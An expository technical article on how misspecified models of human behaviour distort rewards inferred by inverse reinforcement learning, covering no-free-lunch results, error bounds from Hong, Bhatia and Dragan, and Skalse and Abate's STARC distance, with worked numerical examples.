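# How misspecified human models distort inferred rewards

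## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and why it needs a model of the person

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to work out what people want from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation and action, and a computer searches for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL starts with a record of behaviour and looks for a reward function that would account for it. The method is most useful where nobody can write the reward down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast chess, where the reward can be based on wins, draws and losses, with training a robot to scramble an egg. The largest application they know of comes from Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters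 to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

People's actions depend on more than what they want. People also have habits and false beliefs, plan only so far ahead, and sometimes press the wrong button. A system that infers what people want from what they do therefore needs a model of how wants lead to actions, and decades of psychology and economics have not produced one that is exactly right. How badly a wrong model distorts the inferred reward matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, because a system that optimises the inferred reward will also optimise the distortion.

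### Rewards, policies and human models

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states s (the situations a person can be in), a set of actions a, probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each next state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. The reward function r(s, a; θ) depends on parameters θ that the observer does not know, such as how much a driver minds hills. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that someone takes action a in state s. The value Q(s, a; θ) of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards the person can expect afterwards. In a one-off choice, the value is just the reward.

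A human model is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, write π̃(a | s; θ) for the policy that the learner assumes and π*(a | s; θ) for the way the person really acts, given the same θ. The human model is misspecified when the two differ. Other researchers speak of a behavioural model, among them *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which lists the three that most IRL algorithms rely on. One is perfect optimisation. Another is maximum causal entropy, under which the person seeks reward but also acts as randomly as the pursuit of reward allows. The third is Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are likelier but mistakes occur:

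π̃(a | s; θ) = exp(Q(s, a; θ)/σ) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(s, a′; θ)/σ)

The parameter σ sets the amount of noise in the person's choices. The person almost always takes the best action when σ is near zero, and chooses nearly uniformly at random when σ is large.

Economists and computer scientists arrive at this formula with different stories, as Rawat and Rust explain. In the economists' version the person picks the best option every time, but part of what moves them is hidden from the observer, so the choices only look random. In the computer scientists' version the randomness is real, and the person has a direct preference for it. Either way, with σ set to 1, the formula has a convenient consequence:

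log[π̃(a | s) / π̃(a′ | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

The left side is the log-odds of choosing a over a′. So if the person is Boltzmann-rational, an observer can calculate how much better one action is for them than another by counting their choices and taking a logarithm.

Real data are finite and cover many states, so in practice the learner fits θ by maximum likelihood. That means choosing the parameters under which the recorded actions would have been most probable. For n recorded state-action pairs (s_t, a_t), the inferred parameters are

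θ̃ = argmin_θ (1/n) Σ_t −log π̃(a_t | s_t; θ)

and θ* stands for the parameters the person really has. The assumed policy π̃ sits inside the sum. Replace it with another human model and the same record will in general give another θ̃.

To say how wrong a human model is, Hong and colleagues use the KL divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another:

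D_KL(π* ‖ π̃) = Σ_a π*(a | s; θ) log[π*(a | s; θ) / π̃(a | s; θ)]

It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Because it averages over the actions the person takes, it is large when the human model gives almost no probability to an action the person often takes, and much smaller when the model gives some probability to actions the person never takes.

### One record of choices, three rewards

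Suppose a person chooses between A and B a hundred times and takes A eighty times. Let θ be how much better A is for the person, negative if B is better. For two options the Boltzmann formula reduces to

P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

The log-likelihood of the record is 80 log P(A) + 20 log(1 − P(A)). Its slope in θ is 80 − 100·P(A), which is zero when P(A) = 0.8. The odds are then four to one, so θ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which means the person likes A a good deal better than the alternative.

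Suppose the person also has a habit of reaching for A, perhaps because A sits on the left, and that this habit adds b to the log-odds regardless of what the two options are worth. The human model becomes P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ+b))), and the best fit becomes θ = 1.39 − b. The last column below gives the KL divergence between the person's real choices and the habit-free model's predictions from the person's true θ.

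| Habit b | True θ | What the person prefers | KL divergence of the habit-free model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | A, clearly | 0 |
| 1 | 0.39 | A, slightly | 0.095 |
| 2 | −0.61 | B | 0.42 |

All three rows give A a probability of exactly 0.8, so they make the record equally likely. No number of further choices of the same kind would break the tie. A learner that assumes no habit will infer 1.39 in every case, and in the last case it will keep bringing the person A when they would rather have B.

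Swapping the positions of A and B shows whether the choices follow the object or the side, and so how much position contributes to the log-odds. It does not establish that position is a habit. The person might enjoy taking the thing on the left, in which case position belongs in the reward function and the person was getting what they wanted. Most people would find that interpretation silly, but they would reject it because of a belief about people that doesn't come from the counts.

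### Any reward fits any behaviour

In the example, θ can take any value as long as b compensates. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove the general version. Instead of a hundred choices, their observer has complete knowledge of the environment and of the person's policy π̇, including what the person would do in states that never come up. For simplicity, policies are deterministic, with one action per state, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. They call a human model a planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with the person when p(R) = π̇, and the observer's task is to find the right compatible pair.

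Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Since this works for any R, even perfect knowledge of behaviour rules out no reward function.

An assistant that can't rule out any reward function also can't find a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for corrupted reward signals. The regret of a policy under a reward function R is the gap between the best achievable total reward and the total that the policy achieves. For any policy, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

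Three of the compatible pairs are useful for what follows, because they are so easy to build.

The first pair combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with a planner that ignores its input and always returns the person's policy, π̇. On this reading, the person wants nothing, and their behaviour doesn't depend on reward. The second pair combines a reward function R_π̇, which gives 1 to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to everything else, with a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Here the person wants to do everything they do. Rawat and Rust note a closely related result in economics, that the logarithm of the choice probabilities, used as a reward, fits any behaviour perfectly. The third pair flips both signs, so the reward is −R_π̇ and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. In this case the person hates everything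 they do and consistently does it anyway.

That last construction works for any pair. The negated planner −p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) is compatible with the person, then so is (−p, −R), because −p(−R) = p(R) = π̇. In the choice between A and B, the negated pair describes someone with θ = −1.39 who tends to choose the worse option, and so also takes A 80% of the time.

Opposite rewards can explain the same act even when the person is acting sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice at a poker table, holding a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out that he is unlikely to hold those tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and believe from his betting that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other, and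 in each case calling is sensible given what Alice believes about Bob's cards.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not settle it

The problem raised by results of this kind, known as no-free-lunch theorems, is usually easy to solve. Infinitely many hypotheses fit any set of scientific data, and scientists choose among them using Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest. Nobody seriously believes that a person always acts against their own preferences, and one might hope that this is because the explanation is needlessly complicated.

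It is not complicated, at least on the standard measure. Armstrong and Mindermann take the complexity of a pair to be its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Start with the shortest compatible pair (p, R), whatever that is. Applying p to R yields the policy π̇, and this costs one short instruction. Wrapping π̇ in a planner that ignores its input, and attaching a zero reward, costs a few more. So

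K(zero-reward pair) ≤ K(shortest pair) + c

where c is the length of those extra instructions. The other two degenerate pairs come out of π̇ just as cheaply, so all three lie within c of the minimum. The same reasoning covers negation. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes one short instruction and so does turning it back, which means that the two can never differ in length by more than c. If the correct account of a person is simple, then so is the account with all their wants reversed.

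The proofs of these steps assume that the programming language can express the basic operations briefly. Not every language does, since one could design a language in which the correct pair has the one-character name "0" and every rival takes millions of characters. Counting running time as well as length does not help much, because the zero-reward pair runs about as fast as the policy itself, and the other two pairs remain competitive if the planner may read the source code of the reward function.

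No one has proved that the correct pair is longer than the degenerate ones. If it were the shortest, Occam's razor would still select it, however slim the margin. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is not close to the shortest (their Conjecture 9), and they describe their case as mostly qualitative. First, a correct pair has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one well-known experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The planner must include the sizes of those effects and thousands like them. For the degenerate pairs, the shortfall from optimal behaviour is trivial to compute. Second, judgements about what counts as rational vary between cultures, between individuals, and in one person from day to day, so any particular judgement contains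 information that is not in the behaviour. They add that philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple recipe without finding one.

Armstrong has since put the worry more bluntly in a short talk, saying that one of the simplest explanations of human behaviour is that people are fully rational and always make the best decision they can.

The best reply accepts what is proved and disputes the conjecture. If human behaviour comes from a planner working on a reward, then the shortest program for the behaviour may well be the one that runs that planner on that reward. The degenerate pairs all contain the policy, so each would then contain the correct pair plus some extra code, and would be slightly longer. None of the three considerations counts against this. The correct pair is complicated, but that matters only if something shorter produces the same behaviour. It also holds information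 missing from the behaviour, but the same is true of any program and its output. For example, a program that prints a million digits of pi contains a formula the digits do not display, and is far shorter than the digits. And physicists have not finished their search for simple laws either, but few people take that as evidence against Occam's razor. The whole argument seems to apply equally to physics, where one could always posit an empty initial state and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. If it does, something is probably wrong with the argument.

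This reply seriously weakens the case for Conjecture 9, which is unproven and less well supported than the rest of the paper. But it leaves the reversed pair (−p, −R) within a few instructions of the correct one in length. Even a small gap can matter. Under a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit, the correct pair would be favoured by about a thousand to one if it were ten bits shorter. However, switching from one reasonable programming language to another can shift lengths by more than that, and further observations can't widen the gap because both pairs predict the same behaviour everywhere. The reply also assumes that the brain contains a separate planner and reward, but an evolved brain may not divide up that way.

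*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes identical predictions. An engineer can believe either theory and a satellite will go to the same place. But the choice between two accounts of a person matters even when their predictions are identical, because the assistant will act on the reward it infers, and the rewards inferred from the two accounts may favour opposite actions.

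The learner therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. No amount of observation can supply these. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about what a third person wants and where that person is being foolish. The assumptions need not be elaborate. Another post, *toy model of preference bias and extra information*, gives a small example in which identifying the true mix of bias and preference takes log₂ 6 bits (about 2.6) beyond what the behaviour provides. Even looking inside Alice's head at the poker table would require assuming that the parts of her brain that seem to estimate probabilities actually do so.

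Boltzmann rationality is also a strong normative assumption. Adopting it, or any more refined human model, avoids the no-free-lunch theorem by assuming a particular planner. That rules out most reward functions, though several may still fit the behaviour equally well. The assumed planner is still somewhat wrong, and Hong and colleagues find that the effect on the inferred reward depends on the kind of error in the model. They do not discuss the theorem or cite Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, so the connection drawn here is not theirs.

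In the choice between A and B, a learner that ignores a habit of size b gets θ wrong by exactly b, so it infers the wrong preference only if the true one is weaker than the habit. But that example has two options, one unknown number, and a habit whose strength doesn't depend on what the person wants. Real human behaviour may not be this simple, which leaves open whether a learner with a nearly correct human model will infer a nearly correct reward.

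## The two theorems of Hong, Bhatia and Dragan on small modelling errors

Whether a nearly correct human model leads to a nearly correct reward depends on how one measures "nearly". Hong and colleagues, who presented their paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023, measure the reward error by the squared distance ‖θ* − θ̃‖². That is, they take the difference between the true and the inferred value of each parameter, square it, and add up the results. For the error in the human model they use two measures, both built on the KL divergence:

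worst-case error = sup_{s, θ} D_KL(π*(· | s; θ) ‖ π̃(· | s; θ))

average error = E_s D_KL(π*(· | s; θ*) ‖ π̃(· | s; θ*))

The worst-case error is the largest divergence over all states and all rewards a person could have. The average error is calculated using only the person's actual reward, and weights each state by how often they visit it. A model can therefore have a small average error and still be badly wrong about rarely visited states, or about people with different rewards.

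Hong and colleagues also assume that θ* is unique, meaning that no other parameters fit the behaviour equally well under the person's true policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to both this assumption and the use of squared distance, but the theorems are easier to follow if we accept them for now.

### A tiny error that reverses the inferred reward

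The pessimistic result, Theorem 2 in the paper, concerns continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed policy π̃, dataset and ε > 0, there is a true policy π* whose worst-case error is below ε, but for which the inferred reward is about as wrong as the range of parameters allows. Hong and colleagues state that the squared error is at least half the largest squared distance between any two parameter values. If θ̃ lies in the middle of the range, no parameter value is that far from it and the factor is a quarter, which barely weakens the result.

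The proof exploits a difference between likelihood and KL divergence. The likelihood of a dataset depends on the probability density at exactly the observed actions. The KL divergence averages over all actions, and a very narrow interval contains almost no probability, so multiplying the density inside it many times over barely changes the divergence. Let θ′ be far from θ̃, and suppose the true policy agrees with the assumed one, except that a person with reward θ′ has a narrow spike in density around each action in the dataset. Inferring the reward from the data then gives θ′ under the true policy but still gives θ̃ under the assumed one.

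Hong and colleagues illustrate the construction with a bandit, a decision problem with only one state. In a version with simple numbers, a person sets a dial to a value a between 0 and 1, which is worth θa to them, with θ between −1 and 1. They want the dial high if θ is positive and low if it is negative. The learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with σ = 1, so the density at a is proportional to exp(θa). It observes one setting, 0.9. The best fit is θ̃ = 1, which gives that setting a density of 1.43.

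For a person with θ = −1, the model gives a density of only 0.64 at 0.9. Suppose such a person actually has a density of 10 in an interval 0.0001 wide around 0.9, and otherwise behaves almost exactly as the model predicts. The KL divergence is then 0.0018 for θ = −1 and zero for every other value of θ. The person lands in the interval one time in a thousand. When they do, a learner with the true human model would infer θ = −1, because no other value gives a density close to 10 there. The learner with the Boltzmann model infers θ = 1 and turns the dial all the way up for someone who wants it all the way down. Making the interval ten times narrower cuts the divergence by a factor of ten and changes neither inference.

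Hong and colleagues fairly call such biases adversarial. A real person's biases exist before the data do, so they would have to fall by coincidence at exactly the settings that the learner later records. The person would also almost never produce such data. With ten observations and ten such intervals, which together hold 1% of the probability, the chance that all ten fall inside them is one in 10²⁰. So Theorem 2 rules out any guarantee that relies on a small KL divergence alone and covers every possible dataset, but it gives little reason to expect such a failure in practice.

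### A bound in proportion to the error

The optimistic result, Theorem 3, needs a condition called strong log-concavity. With one parameter, it requires the second derivative of log π̃(a | s; θ) with respect to θ to be −c or lower everywhere, for some fixed c > 0. With several parameters, it requires that for all θ and θ′

log π̃(a | s; θ′) ≤ log π̃(a | s; θ) + ∇log π̃(a | s; θ) · (θ′ − θ) − (c/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

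(The inequality printed in the paper has a sign reversed.) Under this condition the learner's loss is shaped like a bowl, and c sets a minimum for how steeply its sides rise. A modelling error tilts the bowl a little, which barely moves the lowest point if the sides are steep but can move it a long way if the bottom is nearly flat.

Theorem 3 turns this into a bound:

E‖θ* − θ̃‖² ≤ (2/c) × average error

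With unlimited data the proof takes a few lines. Let L(θ) be the average of −log π̃(a | s; θ) over what the person does, so that θ̃ is the value that minimises L. Subtracting the loss at θ̃ from the loss at θ* gives

L(θ*) − L(θ̃) = KL(π*(θ*) ‖ π̃(θ*)) − KL(π*(θ*) ‖ π̃(θ̃))

where each KL is an average over the states the person visits. The last term can't be negative, so the difference is at most KL(π*(θ*) ‖ π̃(θ*)), which is the average error. And because L curves upward at a rate of at least c and has its minimum at θ̃, the loss at θ* must exceed the minimum by at least (c/2)‖θ* − θ̃‖². Putting the two together gives the bound.

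This argument requires only the assumed policy to be log-concave. The learner knows that policy and can check it, whereas nobody can check the shape of the person's true policy. The proof in the paper's appendix assumes that both are log-concave, and one of its steps does not hold in general. It treats the average of log π*(a | s; θ̃) − log π̃(a | s; θ̃) over actions drawn at θ* as a KL divergence at θ̃, which would be correct only if the actions were also drawn at θ̃. In the earlier choice between A and B, with a habit of size 1, this average is −0.065, while the KL divergence at θ̃ is 0.051. The published proof therefore does not establish the theorem, but the shorter argument does, from weaker assumptions.

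The dial satisfies the condition. Its curvature is the variance of the setting, which is at least 0.079 for any θ in the range, so with a KL divergence of 0.0018 the squared error should be at most 0.046. Theorem 2 gives a squared error of 4. Both results are correct because Theorem 2 starts from one dataset and builds a person around it, while the argument for Theorem 3 starts from a person and lets them act indefinitely. If the learner kept watching the person with the odd spike at 0.9, it would settle on θ̃ ≈ −0.994, which is almost exactly right.

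Hong and colleagues describe their bound as linear in the model error, which is true for the squared distance. Cutting the bound on the distance itself tenfold requires cutting the KL divergence a hundredfold. But when a bias is small, the KL divergence grows roughly with its square, so the bound on the distance grows roughly in proportion to the bias. When the habit in the A and B example doubles from 1 to 2, the divergence rises from 0.095 to 0.42 and the bound on the distance rises from 1.09 to 2.30. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives a similar result for errors in the learner's beliefs about hidden states. The bias in the inferred reward shrinks with the square root of that error, up to logarithmic factors.

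Real datasets are finite, which adds sampling error. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, study maximum likelihood estimation when the human model is correct, and find that the squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons. More data can therefore make the sampling error arbitrarily small, but it does not remove the error caused by misspecification.

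### Choices that are almost certain

In the example with a habit of size 1, the person takes A 80% of the time, the true θ is 0.39 and the learner infers 1.39. For a choice between two options, the curvature is P(A)·(1 − P(A)). Between the true and inferred θ, it is lowest at 1.39, where it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The bound is (2/0.16) × 0.095 ≈ 1.19, and the actual squared error is 1. This is tight enough to be useful, because a learner somehow given the average error of 0.095 could conclude that θ is at least 0.29, so the person does prefer A. With a habit of size 2, the bound is 5.3 against an actual squared error of 4, and the learner could no longer determine which option the person prefers.

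The Boltzmann model predicts that a person with θ* = 9.21 will choose A 99.99% of the time. If they actually choose it 99.9% of the time, perhaps because their finger slips nine more times in every ten thousand choices, the KL divergence is about 0.0014, nearly seventy times smaller than in the 80% example. But log-odds of 999 to 1 correspond to θ̃ = 6.91, so the squared error is about 5.3, more than five times larger than before. The bound still holds, because the curvature at θ* is 0.9999 × 0.0001, or about 0.0001, which makes the bound 28.

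This case is more worrying than Theorem 2 because nothing about it is adversarial. The data are unlimited, and most people have the bias. When a choice is almost certain, its probability hardly changes with θ, so a tiny error in the probability corresponds to a large error in θ.

Statisticians have long known about this weakness of the two-option Boltzmann formula, which they call the Bradley–Terry model. *Perfect Sampling from Pairwise Comparisons* (2022) derives that the curvature is at least φ/(1 + φ)² if the odds never exceed φ to 1. This minimum is 0.16 for odds of 4 and 0.0001 for odds of 9,999, and it keeps shrinking towards zero as the odds grow, so no single c > 0 works for every θ in Bradley–Terry choices. Shah and colleagues require strong log-concavity only on a bounded range of values, and they prove that without a bound the worst-case estimation error grows without limit. Theorem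 3 therefore applies only if there is a limit on how strongly a person can prefer one thing to another, and its usefulness depends largely on that limit.

The same quantity governs how much data a learner needs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the sampling error by a multiple of

√[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)], with γ = 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB))

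Here d is the number of parameters, n is the number of comparisons, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. γ is a curvature, not a discount factor, and LB limits the size of the reward. Raising LB from 1 to 10 lowers γ from about 0.2 to 0.00005, so the same guarantee requires about 19 million times as many comparisons.

If the learner still brings the person A, an error in θ is harmless as long as A and B are the only options, but it can matter when there are others. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider options i, j and k, and two models that differ slightly after training. Both give k a 2% chance of being chosen over j. One gives i a 99.99% chance of being chosen over k, and the other gives it 98.01%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the first model's figures imply that people choose i over j 99.5% of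 the time (the paper prints 0.96), and the second's imply an even split. A difference of about two percentage points in the near-certain choice of i over k therefore changes whether i is rated far above j or about equal to it.

### When the bound applies

Skalse and Abate call strong log-concavity "rather opaque" and complain that Hong and colleagues leave it mostly unexamined and do not say whether to expect it in typical cases. This criticism seems too harsh for one-off choices. If the reward is linear in θ, the Boltzmann log-probability is always concave, and only the degree of concavity is uncertain.

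The complaint is much stronger for sequences of decisions, and Hong and colleagues themselves show the condition failing in a 3×3 gridworld, a board on which an agent moves from square to square. A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose a person at a fork can go left for a reward of 1, or right to a room with two prizes, one worth θ and the other −θ. If they will pick the better prize, going right is worth |θ|. Going right is therefore evidence that the person cares about the prizes, but it doesn't show which one they want. Its log-probability is the same at θ = 2 and θ = −2 and lower at zero, which is impossible for a concave function.

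The argument for unlimited data requires only that the average loss curve upward, not that every action satisfy the condition, and watching which prize the person picks may supply the curvature missing at the fork. But some directions have no curvature at all, and Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no amount of data from one environment can determine the reward along them. An example is the reward in a state that nobody can reach in that environment. They judge an inferred reward by how well a policy optimised for it does under the true reward, so a flat direction does no harm until the environment changes. Theorem 3 instead bounds the distance in every direction, so it gives no bound when a flat direction makes c = 0. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues also extend their guarantees to experts who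 do not act as the model assumes, with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour.

Even when c is large, the learner can't measure the average error, because this is the KL divergence at θ*, which the learner doesn't know. It can observe how well the fitted model predicts behaviour, but that is the divergence at θ̃, the term that the proof drops. In the A and B example the fit is perfect whatever the size of the habit, so a good fit is no evidence that the model error is small. As the no-free-lunch result suggests, knowledge of the person's biases has to come from another source, such as experiments in which people play for a reward that the experimenter has set.

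Two corollaries of Theorem 3 show how such knowledge might help. Corollary 4 covers people with false beliefs about what their actions lead to. Let Δ be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the true probabilities of the next state and those the person believes in. The squared reward error is then at most a constant times Δ. The constant is 2|A|R_max/(1 − γ)² divided by c, where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward and γ is again the discount factor. The factor 1 − γ is squared because a person with a false belief misjudges the value of the whole future, which can be as much as R_max/(1 − γ), and makes the same mistake again at every later step.

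In the paper's gridworld, with five actions, a discount factor of 0.98 and a largest reward of 3, the constant is 75,000. If beliefs are off by a total of 0.001, the bound allows a squared error of up to 75/c, which is a weak guarantee when no reward is larger than 3. A direct calculation removes the dependence on the number of actions and lowers the constant to 4R_max/(1 − γ)², or 30,000, which is still far too large to be useful.

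Corollary 5 does the same for short-sightedness, where the person discounts the future more steeply than the model assumes. If the person's discount factor is γ′ and the model's is γ, the direct calculation limits the squared error to at most 4R_max(γ − γ′)/((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)c). With the same largest reward, this limit is 200/c for a person who discounts at 0.97 when the model assumes 0.98. These are upper limits, and actual errors may be far smaller. The corollaries show that, for a fixed c, the reward error goes to zero as the person's beliefs and foresight approach what the model assumes. Only experiments can show how large the error is for biases of a realistic size.

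## Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart, and the opposite verdict of Skalse and Abate

Hong and colleagues proved, in their corollary on short-sightedness, that the error in the inferred reward goes to zero as the person's discount factor approaches the one in the human model. Skalse and Abate proved that the inferred reward can be badly wrong if the two discount factors differ at all, which seems to contradict the corollary. Both results are correct because they use different measures of the distance between rewards and different assumptions about which rewards a person could have.

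### Different rewards, same preferences

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a journey through three states. A person starts in s0 and can go to s2, where the journey ends, either directly or through s1. Here are three possible reward functions, with the value of the route through s1 under two discount factors. The direct route is always worth 5.

| Reward | s0 → s2 | s0 → s1 | s1 → s2 | Via s1, discount 0.90 | Via s1, discount 0.91 |
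|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 5 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| R₂ | 5 | 908 | −1,000 | 8 | −2 |
| R₃ | 5 | −902 | 1,000 | −2 | 8 |

R₂ is R₁ with 900 added to the first step of the route via s1 and 1,000 subtracted from the second. At a discount factor of 0.90, losing 1,000 one step later is equivalent to losing 900 now, so the two changes cancel. A Boltzmann-rational person with this discount factor and σ = 1 goes via s1 about 95% of the time under either reward.

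This change, called potential shaping, assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. In the example, Φ(s1) is 1,000 and the others are zero. After discounting, the Φ(s′) term added at one step is cancelled at the next, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

Two other changes preserve the ranking. One is multiplying the whole reward by a positive number. The other, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution, uses the fact that their rewards can depend on the state an action leads to. It changes the rewards for reaching different states while keeping the action's average reward the same. For example, if an action leads to two states with equal probability, adding 1,000 to the reward for reaching one and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for reaching the other leaves the average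 unchanged. In a given environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

Shaping or redistribution of a Boltzmann-rational person's reward leaves their behaviour unchanged, while any other change to the reward alters it. So a learner with the correct Boltzmann model and unlimited data can infer how the person ranks all policies, but not the exact reward. That ranking is enough to act on the person's behalf in the same environment, and is far more than the learner could infer if the human model were also unknown. A learner that assumes perfect optimisation recovers less, because it can infer only which actions are best, not how the others compare.

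Two of Skalse and Abate's objections to Hong and colleagues follow from this. The first is that squared distance is a poor guide to whether two rewards describe the same preferences. At a discount factor of 0.90, R₁ and R₂ describe the same preferences, yet the squared distance between them is 1.81 million. A very small reward and its negative are close together but describe opposite preferences. The second is that a unique best-fitting reward is rare, since shaping usually supplies others that fit equally well. Hong and colleagues can restore uniqueness by giving the reward few enough parameters, but then the choice of parameters has to be right.

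### STARC distance

Skalse and Abate use a distance called STARC, short for standardised reward comparison. To calculate it, take all the rewards that differ from R by shaping and redistribution, and find the one with the smallest sum of squares. Then divide this by its length (the square root of that sum), unless it is zero. Writing N(R) for the result,

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖N(R₁) − N(R₂)‖

The STARC distance is 0 when the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. In the earlier choice between A and B, a habit of size 1 gives a squared error of 1 but a distance of 0, because the true and inferred rewards both favour A. A habit of size 2 makes the inferred reward favour B, so the distance is 1. The finger slips produced a squared error of 5.3 in a nearly certain choice, but the distance in that case is 0.

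With more options, the distance can take intermediate values. If one diner values three dishes at 1, 0 and 0, and another at 1, 1 and 0, the STARC distance between their rewards is 0.5. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal rewards, but by their formula such rewards are about 0.71 apart, and 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The error is still large, because an assistant that mistakes the first diner's rewards for the second's might serve the second dish, which the first diner doesn't want at all.

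The main argument for STARC is that it limits regret. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of R₁ under policy π. If R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

where U is a constant that doesn't depend on the rewards. The left side is what a person with reward R₁ loses when an assistant with reward R₂ switches from π₁ to π₂. A similar inequality runs the other way. For any two rewards, there are policies for which the loss is at least some fixed fraction of the same product. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

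The term in brackets is the difference between the best and worst outcomes for the person, so STARC measures losses as a share of that difference. Someone who barely prefers tea to coffee counts as much as someone who badly needs one of two medicines. This is reasonable when an assistant serves one person and nothing competes with their wishes, but less so when it has to weigh those wishes against other people's or against the nuisance of asking, because it then needs to know how much the person cares. Squared distance, unlike STARC, reflects how strong the person's preferences are.

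### Close behaviour from opposite rewards

Skalse and Abate call a human model ε-robust to a certain kind of person if every reward that fits the person's behaviour under the model lies within ε of the true one. They also require, among other technical conditions, that some reward fits the behaviour exactly and that the same error bound would hold if the model were correct. For the Boltzmann model and STARC distance, their first theorem shows that the model is ε-robust exactly when the person always acts as it predicts for some reward within ε of their own.

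A wrong temperature passes this test. If the person's choices are twice as noisy as the learner assumes, they act like a model person with half the reward, and halving a reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved that the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in the temperature. The squared error can be arbitrarily large in such cases, so Hong and colleagues' measure can be high even when no decision would change. However, the model tolerates these errors only if the noise is the same in every state, which excludes someone who chooses carefully at work and carelessly at home.

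In the A and B example, a habit of size b fails the test because the learner gets the preference backwards for anyone whose θ lies between −b and 0. Making b smaller reduces the number of such people but does not eliminate them.

Theorem 2 in the 2024 paper generalises this. Suppose the person's policy always differs from the model's prediction by at most δ, under some measure of distance between policies. The inferred reward is then guaranteed to be within ε of the true one if and only if the model predicts policies more than δ apart for any two rewards more than ε apart.

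For one direction of the proof, suppose the true reward is R* and the learner infers R̃. The person's actual policy is then the one the model predicts for R̃, and it is also within δ of the model's prediction for R*. The two predictions are therefore within δ of each other, so R̃ and R* are within ε. For the other direction, suppose two rewards are more than ε apart but the model's predictions for them are within δ. Suppose also that people with either of these rewards act as the model predicts for the other, while everyone else acts as the model predicts for their own reward. Nobody deviates from the model by more than δ, but the learner infers the wrong reward for people who have either of the two.

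According to Theorem 3, if people may have any reward, no continuous human model has the required property under STARC distance for any ε below 1 and any positive δ. (A model is continuous if small changes in the reward produce small changes in the policy, as in the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models.) For example, in the choice between A and B, the Boltzmann model gives A a probability of 50.25% when θ = 0.01 and 49.75% when θ = −0.01, and the KL divergence between these policies is about 0.00005. The two rewards express opposite preferences, so the STARC distance between them is 1, yet the policies become arbitrarily close as θ shrinks towards 0.

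Skalse and Abate concede that this "is not too concerning by itself", since few people are so close to indifferent about everything. Requiring every reward to have the same size would not exclude such people, however. Suppose A is worth 100.005 and B is worth 99.995, or the other way round. Both rewards have the same size, a length of about 141, but the person is as close to indifferent as before, because adding 100 to both values makes the reward larger without strengthening the preference between A and B. In a larger environment, shaping can increase a reward's size in a similar way, and Skalse and Abate use it to prove that Theorem 3 still holds when all rewards have the same size.

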